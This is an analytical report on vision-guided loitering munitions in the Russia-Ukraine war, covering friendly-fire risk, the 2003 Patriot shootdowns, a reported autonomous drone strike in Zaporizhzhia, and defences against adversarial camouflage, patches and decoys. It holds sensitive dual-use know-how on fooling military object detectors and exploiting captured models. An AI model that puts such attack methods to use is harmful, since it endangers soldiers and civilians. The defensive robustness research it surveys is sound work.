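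A detector learns to recognise a vehicle's type, not which side it belongs to. Russia and Ukraine both use tanks and trucks of Soviet design, and each has captured vehicles from the other. If the software on a Ukrainian drone labels a Ukrainian T-72 as a tank, the label is correct, but a strike would kill a Ukrainian crew.

Armies paint marks on their vehicles, such as the letter Z on many Russian ones, so their own soldiers can recognise them. These marks are hard to make out in a small camera's image. With the 60-degree camera from the earlier examples, a half-metre letter is less than 2 pixels wide at 500 metres, and it may be on a side facing away from the camera. When no operator is watching, the main protection for friendly vehicles is therefore the search area, which should contain few of them.

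No public report appears to describe a vision-guided drone selecting and striking its own side's troops. The lack of reports is a poor guide to how often this happens, because an army has good reason to conceal such a strike and the explosion may destroy the evidence.

Soldiers report friendly fire against their own drones. UNIAN, citing Business Insider, reports that Ukrainian troops often cannot tell whose drone is overhead, so they shoot at it, jam every radio-controlled drone nearby or cut the control cable of a fibre-optic one. Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian manufacturer Frontline Robotics called friendly fire and friendly jamming one of the main causes of equipment losses at the front, but nobody has published a count. According to the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET's *Russian anti-aircraft drone accidentally shot down its own "Molniya"*, a Russian interceptor drone operator made the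 same mistake, hitting a Molniya from his own side that was carrying two smaller attack drones.

People, not detectors, made these errors, but the errors show how hard it is to tell friend from enemy by appearance when both sides fly similar drones. They also show how troops protect themselves from a drone they cannot identify. Jamming a control link or cutting a cable would not stop an autonomous munition that has neither, so soldiers threatened by one from their own side would have to shoot it down or take cover.

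### How hiding some vehicles endangers others

Paint that hides enemy trucks can make a weapon more likely to strike friendly or civilian vehicles, even if the detector makes no additional false positives. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a search area holds 5 enemy trucks and 40 other vehicles, 10 friendly and 30 civilian. The detector reports 80% of the enemy trucks and mistakes 5% of the other vehicles for enemy trucks. The weapon then strikes one of the reported vehicles at random. On average, the detector reports 4 enemy trucks and 2 other vehicles, so 2 of its 6 reports are wrong.

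The enemy now paints its trucks, and the detector finds only 20% of them. It correctly identifies 1 enemy truck on average but still misidentifies 2 other vehicles as enemy trucks, so 2 of its 3 reports are wrong.

| | Enemy trucks reported | Friendly vehicles reported | Civilian vehicles reported | Share of reports that are wrong | Share that are friendly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No paint | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 33% | 8% |
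| Enemy trucks painted | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 67% | 17% |
| Enemy trucks fully hidden | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 100% | 25% |

The paint doubles the chance that a strike hits a friendly vehicle and raises the chance that it hits a civilian one from 25% to 50%. The weapon still strikes something, but most strikes no longer hit enemy trucks. If the paint hid all five trucks, the detector would still report at least one other vehicle in about 87% of searches, assuming its errors are independent.

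The danger grows faster if the army keeps launching munitions until it has hit a set number of enemy trucks. If each munition finds the same mix of vehicles, the army needs about 6 munitions to hit four trucks without the paint and 12 with it. The expected number of friendly vehicles hit quadruples, from 0.5 to 2.

These figures depend on the weapon choosing at random. Real software would more likely rank its detections, perhaps by confidence score. Unpainted enemy trucks would usually rank highest, so the initial danger would be smaller than 8%. Paint that lowers their scores would also lower their rank, so the relative increase in danger could be greater than in the example. If the weapon can return without striking, or an operator rejects incorrect reports, missed enemy trucks would no longer lead to strikes on other vehicles.

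The 5% error rate is also too low if both armies drive the same trucks. Suppose the detector reports the 10 friendly trucks at the same rate as the enemy ones. It then reports 8 friendly trucks, 4 enemy trucks and 1.5 civilian vehicles, and 59% of strikes hit the launching side even without deception. If the enemy paints its trucks, this rises to 76%. No army would knowingly send a weapon to search autonomously in an area with this many friendly trucks, but it might do so by mistake if it did not know where its own trucks were.

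### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three crew members. In this well-documented case, identification errors were rare but caused a large share of the weapon's engagements to hit friendly forces. Patriot finds its targets by radar and had human crews, and nobody reported that an enemy had deceived it, so the shootdowns are a precedent for misidentification but not for visual deception.

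In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery shot it down in self-defence. According to Brookings, the American crew acted on the computer's recommendation. The aircraft should have identified itself through its identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which answers a coded radio signal. The Register (2004) reports that a British inquiry linked the shootdown to a failure of that system and to inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft. The Cove, an Australian Army site, also stresses that several problems combined.

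Commanders responded by keeping the launchers on standby, so that a person could check again before a missile was fired. This safeguard failed on 2 April. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that radar interference had produced a false ballistic-missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to be made ready. He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The officer either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

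Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, had warned before the war against using the automatic mode. He argues that the Army naively trusted the software and did not train its crews to supervise it, and he thinks the officer did not deserve the recommended reprimand. He is partly defending his own earlier advice, but the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion. It found that crews had learned to trust a largely automatic system designed for heavy missile attacks, and recommended giving crews more control.

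The board's figures also show that a low error rate can be misleading. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or about one per 20,500 sorties. But Patriot engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, so the two aircraft made up 18% of its 11 engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The share was high even though the batteries hardly ever mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile, because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles.

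The board also counted a third incident, in which the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it. Armed forces have continued to make such mistakes. In December 2024 the crew of a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine. Both of the fighter's crew members ejected safely.

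A loitering munition over enemy territory should meet far fewer friendly targets than Patriot did, but it has less help in recognising them. Patriot could request identification from an aircraft, although that system performed poorly, whereas most trucks carry no equipment that could respond to such a request from a drone. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) adds that the kind of misidentification that killed the Tornado's crew can now be built into a model's training data. Developers copy the same model to every munition, so if one misidentifies a friendly vehicle, the others are likely to do the same.

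### A search area over friendly ground

The search area protects friendly vehicles only if the munition's estimate of its own position is accurate. An expert interviewed by UNN said that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own, for example, could threaten friendly forces or civilians if a system error occurred on the way. He did not cite a case in which this had happened.

A drone that flies one degree off course for 200 kilometres ends up about 3.5 kilometres from its intended path. A munition that hunts trucks far behind the front would probably still be over enemy territory. The same error is more dangerous to the side that launched the munition if it flies along the front or searches close to it.

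Errors in the estimated distance can be worse. Suppose a munition has to fly 50 kilometres, including the last 10 over enemy ground, before it starts searching. It flies at 100 kilometres an hour and estimates distance from its airspeed and flight time. If it meets a headwind of 20 kilometres an hour, it will have covered only 40 kilometres after half an hour, so it starts searching right above the front line. Even if the detector works perfectly, it can then choose a friendly truck.

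A real munition would normally correct such errors by satellite navigation, but both armies jam satellite signals. Some drones, such as the experimental Molniya, can also compare the ground below with stored pictures. Those pictures may match poorly after heavy snow or shelling, and fields can look alike. The expert's warning is therefore plausible, but there is no public data on how often a munition searches the wrong area.

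If operators still have video, they may notice an unfamiliar road or village and call off the attack. An autonomous munition would need a separate check on its position before it could strike, because the confidence score for a truck does not indicate where the truck is.

### Redirecting a weapon on purpose

An opponent may try to control where the munition strikes as well as hide from it. A good dummy can draw the munition away from a real truck, and the attack in *Banshee* made trackers switch from one person to another. Neither method sends the weapon back to its launch point. These methods can harm the launching side's soldiers only if the false target is within the weapon's view and the soldiers are close enough to be hit.

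These conditions are hard to meet far behind the front, where few of the launching side's soldiers are present. They are more likely to hold near the front, where positions change hands and vehicles from both armies may be a few hundred metres apart. Even there, the opponent usually cannot tell when a munition will arrive or which object it will target. Drawing it towards an empty dummy is also simpler and serves nearly the same purpose.

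There appears to be no public case in which an opponent used a pattern, paint or a decoy to turn a vision-guided munition against the side that launched it, although the way the software works makes this possible. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a successful redirection would look much like an ordinary mistake. To tell the two apart, investigators would need the weapon's video or an intact computer, as well as proof that the opponent had prepared the false target.

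### Munitions spent on dummies

Dummies harm the launching side more predictably than paint does, because each dummy that works makes it waste a munition. Suppose the enemy in the worked example leaves its trucks unpainted but adds five dummies, which the detector identifies as trucks as often as it does real ones.

| | Munitions per enemy truck hit | Cost per enemy truck hit | Chance that a strike hits a friendly vehicle |
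|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No deception | 1.5 | $6,900–9,000 | 8% |
| Paint | 3 | $13,800–18,000 | 17% |
| Five dummies | 2.5 | $11,500–15,000 | 5% |
| Paint and five dummies | 7 | $32,200–42,000 | 7% |

The costs use the two reported prices of a Hornet, $4,600 and $6,000, but the other numbers are invented. Dummies make each strike less likely to hit a friendly vehicle because some mistaken strikes hit dummies instead. But if an army launches more munitions to make up for the dummies, it still hits, on average, one friendly vehicle for every eight enemy trucks, the same as with no deception.

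Paint and dummies work especially well together. With paint, the detector reports few real trucks, and dummies add false reports, so the attacker needs seven munitions for each real truck. This result depends on the detector ignoring painted trucks while accepting every dummy as readily as an unpainted truck, which a real army would struggle to achieve. The defender must also pay for the dummies.

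An attacker with video can sometimes see that a truck was a dummy made of plywood or rubber. A munition without a data link sends back no video, and a reconnaissance drone's footage may show only smoke and scattered pieces. The army may then count the dummy as a destroyed truck, overestimate its success and keep using a detector that the enemy has learned to fool.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

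On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone hit the wall of an apartment building in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city 14 kilometres from the front line, and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August, the *New York Times* published an investigation of the strike, and most other accounts draw on it.

This was the experimental Molniya that, according to Ukrainian investigators, chose its own aim point after operators sent it to a petrol station. It flew in a group of about six drones, none of which transmitted radio signals, and hit the building before reaching the station. Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a detailed Romanian retelling, names propane tanks as its most likely target.

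Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators provided nearly all the evidence, including the account of the drone's code. They knew the hardware and had access to the wreckage, but Ukraine is a party to the war and has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons.

Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own, but the photographs did not show the drone that killed the three civilians. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) points out that that drone's wreckage does not appear in the *New York Times* article. The reporters photographed modules from two other drones that had failed to explode, and the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita says these came from earlier attacks.

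It is also unclear which drone's computer the investigators read. Meduza reports that Ukrainian officials described the module in the drone that struck the city as unencrypted. ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty*, from Czech public television, says that the drone survived in unexpectedly good condition, which is hard to reconcile with an explosion that killed three people. If the readable code came from one of the unexploded drones, it would show what that drone could do. Investigators would then have to infer from the fatal drone's missing antenna, its radio silence and the other drones in its group that it worked the same way.

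Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting, though in Rzeczpospolita's report her statement depends on the findings being confirmed. Antena 3 accepts that a missing antenna alone does not prove autonomous targeting, because a drone can follow a preset route without one. It argues that a drone on a preset route would not need an Nvidia chip, but the chip could also be for navigation, so the main evidence for autonomous targeting is the code.

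Even if every finding is correct, the drone killed these people because it hit a building on the way to its target, not because it mistook them or their building for propane tanks. A drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall, as could one whose human pilot had lost the video. Nobody reported any visual deception, and the people of Zaporizhzhia put up plastic covers around gas tanks after the strike. We can therefore learn little from the deaths about how often a detector misidentifies objects, but they show how dangerous it is to send a weapon into a city when the people who launched it can no longer stop it.

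### What civilian deaths cost the launching side

If the findings are correct, the drone missed its target but still hit the kind of place Russia meant to attack. Local air-defence officials told the *New York Times* that Russia had aimed its test drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres, according to Antena 3. If Russia deliberately attacks petrol stations, it may not see civilian deaths nearby as harming its own side.

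The strike brought Russia bad publicity. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, called autonomous targeting a risk to the whole world. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* uses the strike to introduce a November 2026 meeting in Geneva, where 128 states will discuss whether to negotiate rules for such weapons. But there is no public evidence that the deaths changed how Russia uses its drones or led to penalties aimed at this weapon. Russia had already faced sanctions and accusations of war crimes for years, so the effect of one strike is hard to isolate.

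A country that depends on foreign weapons and money has more to lose from civilian deaths. Fedorov, the former Ukrainian defence minister, said that the autonomous tests in Crimea had killed no civilians, according to Antena 3. No independent source has confirmed this, but his statement suggests that Ukraine knows how much such deaths could damage its support abroad. Civilian deaths could also lead commanders to restrict a useful weapon or to require an operator's approval where jamming makes that impossible.

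Legal responsibility may be harder to establish when no person chose the specific target, although commanders still decide the area, the target classes and when to launch. Peter Asaro of the Stop Killer Robots campaign considers autonomous target selection a moral line that nobody should cross, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Human rights groups and the Red Cross also oppose such weapons, partly because the software may fail to distinguish civilians from soldiers.

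Supporters reply that a weapon with a camera can be safer than an artillery shell, which lands where it was aimed even if a bus has since arrived there. Antena 3 reports that some experts would require future weapons to carry AI for this reason. A munition that recognised the bus and broke off its attack would save lives. But this advantage depends on how often the detector is right while an opponent is trying to deceive it, so results from a test range with unpainted trucks would overstate it. The Zaporizhzhia drone might also have been safer than a shell for people near the petrol station but still dangerous to everyone along its approach.

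### What wreckage gives away

If a munition fails to explode, the enemy can recover its computer, as happened with some of the experimental Molniyas. Meduza reports that Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the July strike, with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna. Beskrestnov, the presidential adviser, also showed the BBC an intercepted drone that could find and attack targets by itself (*The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*).

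An army that launches many munitions should expect to lose some of them this way. If, for illustration, 5% of them landed with a readable computer, the enemy would have a better than even chance of recovering at least one after 14 launches. At the reported rate of more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, the enemy would recover about 500 in that time.

The target list may be the easiest part to use, since defenders can learn from it what to cover and possibly which vehicles the weapon ignores. The stored terrain images show the munition's planned route, which could help defenders decide where to place nets and guns along it.

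A readable copy of the detector is more useful because it lets an opponent design white-box attacks and test disguises on the actual model. But the public accounts describe only code and terrain images from the Molniyas and do not establish that Ukraine recovered the model's weights in usable form.

Knowing how developers trained the model can also help an opponent. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, said that developers had trained the fatal drone in virtual reality to track particular objects, according to Antena 3. If he is right, its detector may perform poorly on objects with dirt, damage or shadows that the simulation left out. He did not publicly explain how he knew this, and defenders would need to test for the weakness.

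Investigators can learn less about a weapon's software from its parts than about its suppliers. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian investigators have linked the Jetson Orin to four families of Russian weapons. According to The Insider, markings on the module in one of them, the S-71M cruise missile, show that the module was made in March 2025, after Western export restrictions had begun. Such markings could help investigators trace sellers. But weapons with the same computer can use different detectors, so what Ukraine learns from a Molniya may not apply to the cruise missile.

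The launching side can learn little from a failed attack. The experimental Molniyas had no antennas to send back data, so Russia would have had to rely on reconnaissance drones or informants in the city to learn what happened. They might report that a drone had hit a wall, but they could not see which objects its detector had found or how it had scored them. Ukrainian investigators with an intact computer could therefore understand a failed attack better than the Russians who launched it. Rzeczpospolita reports that Minaiev expects Russia to keep looking for errors and correcting them. But the drones Russia has already built will carry the software that Ukraine can read until Russia updates them.

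## Defences against visual deception and what they cost

Some defences change only how developers train the detector, so they add nothing to the weapon's weight or power use. Others require more computing or a second sensor, which are harder to fit on a cheap munition, or a person's approval, which is harder to rely on under jamming.

### Retraining on new appearances

Developers can respond to striped trucks by adding pictures of them to the training images. Zhang and colleagues measured how well this kind of retraining works in simulated images from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from echoes collected along an aircraft's path. They trained a detector to find and identify ten types of military vehicle, then added a simulated corner reflector to the centre of each vehicle. A reflector about 30 centimetres wide shows up as a bright spot that can obscure anything near it.

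The reflectors cut the detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random around the scene had no measurable effect. Retraining the detector on vehicles with reflectors brought its mean average precision back up to 56%.

This was an easy case because the opponent kept using the same reflector in the same place. The researchers expect that a large enough reflector could hide the whole scene, and retraining cannot restore details the sensor never recorded. They still consider reflectors a poor way to hide, partly because bright spots attract attention.

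Retraining on ordinary pictures helps less against computed patterns. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested defences using aerial pictures of the side street where Du and colleagues had tried their patches. They retrained the YOLOv3 detector on 780 of these pictures, altered to imitate different weather. This raised its average score for cars carrying a computed patch from 0.14 to 0.36. But when they computed a new patch to fool the retrained detector, the score fell back to 0.14.

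These defences mainly require labelled pictures and time. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks after someone notices the problem, and installing it takes hours. The opponent can then repaint, and the process has to be repeated.

### Training on adversarial examples

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it. They compute a pattern that causes a large error, adjust the model's weights to reduce that error, and repeat:

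best weights = the w that minimises the average of (the largest error that any allowed pattern can cause in a model with weights w)

Adversarial training may make the model worse at recognising ordinary objects. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that every adversarial training scheme it reviewed lowered accuracy. *IPG* (2025) found only a small loss when half of the training pictures were free of patterns. Wang and colleagues tried adversarial training on their small set of pictures, but the training was unstable and the model performed badly even without an attack.

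Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on what share of trucks carry patterns. Suppose adversarial training lowers the detection rate for plain trucks from 80% to 75% but raises it for patterned trucks from 20% to 60%. The detector then finds more trucks overall only if more than one in nine carries a pattern.

Training on small patches may not protect against a pattern that covers a whole truck, which is the kind a distant camera is most likely to resolve. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem for people wearing patterned clothes by training on small patches, placed where the model was most sensitive, combined with faint changes across the whole image. The Faster R-CNN detector then reached an average precision of 60% and 56% against two kinds of adversarial clothing. Against one of them, this was a gain of 29.7% over earlier defences. Training took about as much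 computing as usual because each step improved both the attack and the model. The researchers did not test vehicles seen from above.

*ARMOR* uses a simpler method that computes no patterns during training. Developers put patches of random noise on the cars in the training pictures and black out everything outside the boxes that mark them, so the model has to learn from the cars themselves. Training on these pictures alone produced many false positives, because the model learned to treat any area that wasn't black as a car. Adding the original pictures back in a final round of training largely solved the problem.

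The table shows the average score for cars in the side street. The printed patch was computed on the original detector.

| Detector | No patch | Patch computed on the original detector | Patch computed on this detector | Printed patch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Trained further on local pictures | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

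ARMOR kept the average score above the usual threshold of 0.5 even when the attacker knew about the defence. But scores varied so widely from car to car that, if they followed a bell curve, an average of 0.62 would still leave about a quarter of the cars below the threshold. The strongest attack the researchers tried lowered the average to 0.48, which would hide roughly half of the cars.

The defence also worked on YOLOv11 nano, a 5-megabyte model that would suit a small drone much better than the 241-megabyte YOLOv3. Its average score was 0.68 both without a patch and with one computed on YOLOv3. The researchers did not compute a patch against the small model itself, which an opponent who had captured a munition might do.

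ARMOR does not slow the detector down, but it made it less reliable on images with motion blur. In a test with moving toy cars and no patch, the detector with ARMOR had an average score of 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the detector trained only on local pictures. A fast-moving munition may also record blurred images, so this weakness could matter during its final approach.

The same experiments suggest that lowering the detection threshold would be an even easier defence. A patch could cut the locally trained detector's score for cars to 0.14, but the detector's average precision stayed at 95%, so the cars still scored higher than almost everything else. A very low threshold would have detected most of them with few false alarms. However, the test pictures came from the same street as the training pictures, and a threshold that low could produce many more false alarms on an unfamiliar road.

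### Scrambling images and keeping models in reserve

Zhang and colleagues also tried two ways of making an opponent's knowledge less useful, using the small image classifier from their earlier tests. The first was to shuffle the pixels of every image before the classifier received it. Attacks became much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model. But shuffling also destroys many of the patterns of neighbouring pixels that the classifier relies on, so its accuracy fell by 20 percent even without an attack. The method also depends on keeping the shuffling order secret, and an opponent might find that order in a captured munition.

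The second defence was to train several models, use one and keep the others in reserve in case an opponent stole the one in use. The researchers divided the training data among three models, which made each of them weaker. Under a black-box attack, the three models reached only 10% to 12% accuracy, hardly better than guessing, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. The researchers conclude that keeping models in reserve may make sense only when theft is very likely.

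Some munitions land intact, so there is a real risk that an enemy will recover one and steal its model. Developers could train every reserve model on all the data to avoid the accuracy lost by training each on only part of it, but the models would then be more alike, and a pattern computed on the stolen model would be more likely to fool its replacement.

### Spotting the patch

A pattern that hides a truck may itself be easy to find. Van Etten tested this in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022), while at In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. He trained a detector to find ten published camouflage patches in satellite images. It scored 0.999 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

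He then made 24 new patches to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone photographs, and trained a patch detector on ten of them. It averaged 0.68 across all 24. An ordinary detector averaged 0.55 on the same kinds of vehicle without patches, so the patches were on average 24% more detectable than the objects they were meant to hide. Larger and less transparent patches hid vehicles better but were easier to spot.

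Two black-and-white patches largely escaped the patch detector, with scores of 0.13 and 0.12. One of them also lowered the vehicle detector's score to 0.25, the lowest for any patch. Van Etten suspects they escaped because they looked different from the ten patches used in training. The patch detector therefore has the same weakness as the detector it protects, and an opponent can exploit it by changing the pattern's style. He added all the patches digitally, so the results do not show how easily a drone would spot printed ones.

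A weapon that finds a patch still needs a rule for how to respond. If it treats every patch as a sign of a hidden truck, the opponent can put patches on dummies, and the weapon may target a civilian car with an unusual print on its roof. Many defences instead erase the suspected patch and run the detector on the rest of the image.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 patch defences, nine of them across 11 detectors. Patches meant to hide people reduced average precision to 31%, and the three best defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76%. PAD also held up well against attackers who knew about it, while another defence, SAC, was easy to bypass. But PAD took about 30 seconds per image, and in tests with printed patches it tended to misidentify people as patches. A munition flying at 100 kilometres an hour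 covers more than 800 metres in 30 seconds, so it could hit the ground before PAD finished processing one image.

An opponent can also make a patch look more natural. In the same comparison, the defences added little protection against two kinds of natural-looking patch, but these patches were weak attacks even without a defence, leaving average precision at 71% to 73%. Making a patch harder to spot therefore makes it much less effective.

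Another group of defences offers a mathematical guarantee against patches, but Zheng and colleagues explain that it holds only if the patches do not exceed the size and number that the defence assumes. In a test that met these conditions, the two defences with a guarantee reached an average precision of about 70%, compared with more than 80% for the best defences without one.

### Comparing scales and frames

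Zhang and colleagues recommend running detectors on enlarged and reduced copies of each image, because a pattern that works at one size may fail at another. If the results disagree, the software can flag the image for a person to check. They did not test this defence, but their printed patches stopped working once the drone was above about 30 metres, where the camera could no longer make out the pattern. An opponent can design a pattern to work at more sizes, although this usually makes it weaker at each one.

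Reduced copies need little computing. An image half as wide and half as high has a quarter of the pixels, so adding a half-size and a quarter-size copy raises the total number of pixels by about 31%. But a truck that is 23 pixels long in the original is 12 in the first copy and 6 in the second, so the detector may miss it in those copies even without a pattern. Doubling the image's width and height preserves small trucks but takes about four times as much computing.

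A munition also gets images at different scales by flying closer. A truck appears three times as large at 100 metres as at 300, so software that stores earlier detections could flag a truck that was found in one frame but not in the next. The comparison takes very little computing, but at 100 kilometres an hour the munition needs about seven seconds to cover those 200 metres. The method also works only if the detector has found the truck at least once.

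Comparing frames does not help against a good dummy, which looks like a truck both from far away and close up.

### Adding a second sensor

Sensor fusion combines data from several kinds of sensor to make one decision. A thermal camera, for example, may pick up the engine heat of a truck whose paint has misled the visible-light detector. It can also expose an unheated dummy.

How much this helps depends on how the software combines the reports. Suppose a visible-light detector reports 80% of plain trucks, 20% of painted trucks and 80% of dummies as targets. A thermal detector reports 70% of trucks, whatever their paint, and 5% of unheated dummies. Each also mistakes 5% of other vehicles for targets, and all the errors are independent.

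| Rule | Plain trucks reported | Painted trucks reported | Unheated dummies reported | Other vehicles reported |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Visible light alone | 80% | 20% | 80% | 5% |
| Either sensor is enough | 94% | 76% | 81% | 10% |
| Both sensors must agree | 56% | 14% | 4% | 0.3% |

Accepting a report from either detector largely defeats the paint, but it doesn't help against dummies and it doubles the danger to other vehicles. Requiring both detectors to agree rejects nearly all the dummies but makes painted trucks even harder to find. The last column understates the danger to other vehicles under this second rule, because civilian trucks also have warm engines and both detectors may mistake them for targets.

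Zhang and colleagues consider fusion a strong defence, partly because the attacks they knew of worked on only one kind of sensor. Newer research has weakened that argument. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a patch whose colours are also meant to produce a misleading pattern in infrared. *MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses differences in how strongly surfaces give off heat, and reports that its patches deceived leading visible-infrared detectors in realistic simulations. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) argues that patterns made only for visible light inherently fail in infrared. Its attack tries to disrupt how the detector matches an object's position in the visible and infrared images.

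An opponent now has published methods for attacking both sensors, but they are harder to use than ordinary paint because the pattern must work in visible-light and infrared images at once. The heat of a running engine may also change how the pattern appears in infrared. None of these papers reports a test against the sensors of a fielded munition.

Poor software can also waste the information from extra sensors. Zhang and colleagues examine a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car with radar, a camera and a laser scanner killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, the software reclassified her at least six times. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep these positions, and investigators reported that this version would have prevented the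 collision.

Paint that makes software classify a truck differently from frame to frame could cause a similar failure in a munition. The researchers recommend that software keep a record of each object and match new reports to that record, even when the class changes. They also warn against a simple majority vote among the three sensors, because two can fail together.

### Limits on area and time

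Commanders can also reduce the harm from errors by limiting where and for how long the munition may search. These limits give the detector fewer objects to misidentify, though they do not make it more accurate. In the earlier example with 5 enemy trucks, 10 friendly vehicles and 30 civilian ones, a search area that excluded all the friendly vehicles would prevent strikes on them. If the enemy trucks were painted, however, 60% of the strikes would still hit civilian vehicles.

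The sooner a munition starts searching after a target is found, the smaller the area it has to search. Ten minutes after a reconnaissance drone sees a truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour, the truck could be anywhere along about 17 kilometres of straight road, counting both directions. After two minutes, that stretch is a little over 3 kilometres. If other traffic is evenly spread, the munition will pass a fifth as many vehicles that it could mistake for the truck.

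Tighter limits make the weapon miss more targets. The opponent can keep trucks under cover until the search time runs out, park them beside civilian vehicles or place dummies in the areas the munition is most likely to search. Commanders also need to choose a safe place for the munition to come down when its time runs out.

### Approval by a person

A person can still recognise a truck under zebra stripes or a computed pattern, and an operator who must approve each strike can stop many false positives. Approval helps much less with trucks that the software never reports. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people monitor the software for patterns of failure. To find missed trucks, those people would also have to check footage in which the software reported nothing.

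Operator approval requires a working link, a clear picture and enough time, and these are hard to have all at once. At 500 metres, the truck in the earlier examples spans 23 pixels, which may be too few for an operator to tell it from a plywood dummy. At 100 metres it spans 116 pixels, but a munition flying at 100 kilometres an hour would reach it in less than four seconds, and the link is more likely to fail as the munition descends. With a zoom lens, the truck spans about 150 pixels at 500 metres. The operator can also have the munition circle to allow more time to look, if it has enough battery power and nobody shoots it down.

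Operators may also defer to the machine's suggestion, as the American crew did when their Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. Suppose a detector reports six vehicles as enemy trucks, four correctly and two wrongly. When the enemy uses paint, it reports only three, one correctly and two wrongly. A careful operator rejects 80% of the wrong reports and 10% of the correct ones. A deferential operator rejects 20% of the wrong reports and none of the correct ones.

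| | Wrong strikes, no paint | Wrong strikes, enemy trucks painted |
|---|---:|---:|
| No approval | 33% | 67% |
| Deferential operator | 29% | 62% |
| Careful operator | 10% | 31% |

The deferential operator makes little difference. Even the careful one approves a larger share of wrong strikes when the enemy uses paint.

An opponent can make careful checking harder by adding dummies. If one operator is watching four drones and all of them report a target within ten seconds, the operator has an average of 2.5 seconds for each. Zhang and colleagues note that enough false alarms may force the army to ignore the system. The opponent can also jam the link between the operator and the munition, so the launching side must decide beforehand whether a munition that has not received approval will abandon its attack. Abandoning the attack protects bystanders but makes jamming an effective defence.

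### What a cheap drone can carry

The Hornet reportedly costs $6,000. If a second sensor and the computer to run it added $2,000, an army could buy only three Hornets for the price of four. The equipment would be worth buying only if it made each munition at least a third more likely to hit its target, for example by raising the chance from 30% to 40%. Equipping 10,000 munitions would cost $20 million. The same equipment would add 1% to the price of a $200,000 missile.

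Computing time limits some defences more than others. At 30 frames a second, the computer has about 33 milliseconds for each image. If the detector takes 25, adding a patch detector of the same size brings the total to 50 and reduces the rate to 20 frames a second. At 100 kilometres an hour, the munition would then move 1.4 metres between processed frames instead of 0.9, which would probably be acceptable. Adding a third model and a double-size copy of each image would reduce the frame rate much further, just when the munition needs to steer accurately.

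Using more power also adds battery weight. Added equipment that drew 20 watts during a 90-minute flight would need 30 watt-hours, which takes roughly 150 grams of battery at 200 watt-hours per kilogram. The sensor, its mount and its wiring would add more. On a small drone, the maker has to offset this weight with a smaller warhead or a shorter range, or build a larger and more expensive airframe.

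Better training is the most practical defence for a cheap munition, because developers pay for it once and can copy the result to every munition. Search limits also add almost no weight. Armies could put a zoom lens, a thermal camera and a larger computer on a reusable reconnaissance drone, which could check targets for many munitions. But the munitions would need to receive its findings through a link that the opponent can jam, or attack using information that is several minutes old.

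## How robustness is tested and what the rules require

An army that pays for a better detector or a second sensor needs to know how often the munition will still strike the wrong object. Published experiments do not measure this rate for a fielded weapon, because none of them used one.

### What a convincing test would contain

The test has to use the munition's own seeker, running the software troops will use in the field. Results from another camera or a larger model may not carry over. RAND's patches worked when researchers pasted them into desert footage but failed when they printed them.

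Each real strike uses up a munition, and 3,000 Hornets would cost about $14 million to $18 million at the reported prices. Testers can instead mount the seeker on a reusable aircraft, fly it towards the vehicles and record which one the software would have struck. The aircraft has to pull out before impact, so testers would still need some real strikes to check the last second or two. The tests should also cover the flight to the search area, since the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia hit a building on the way to its target.

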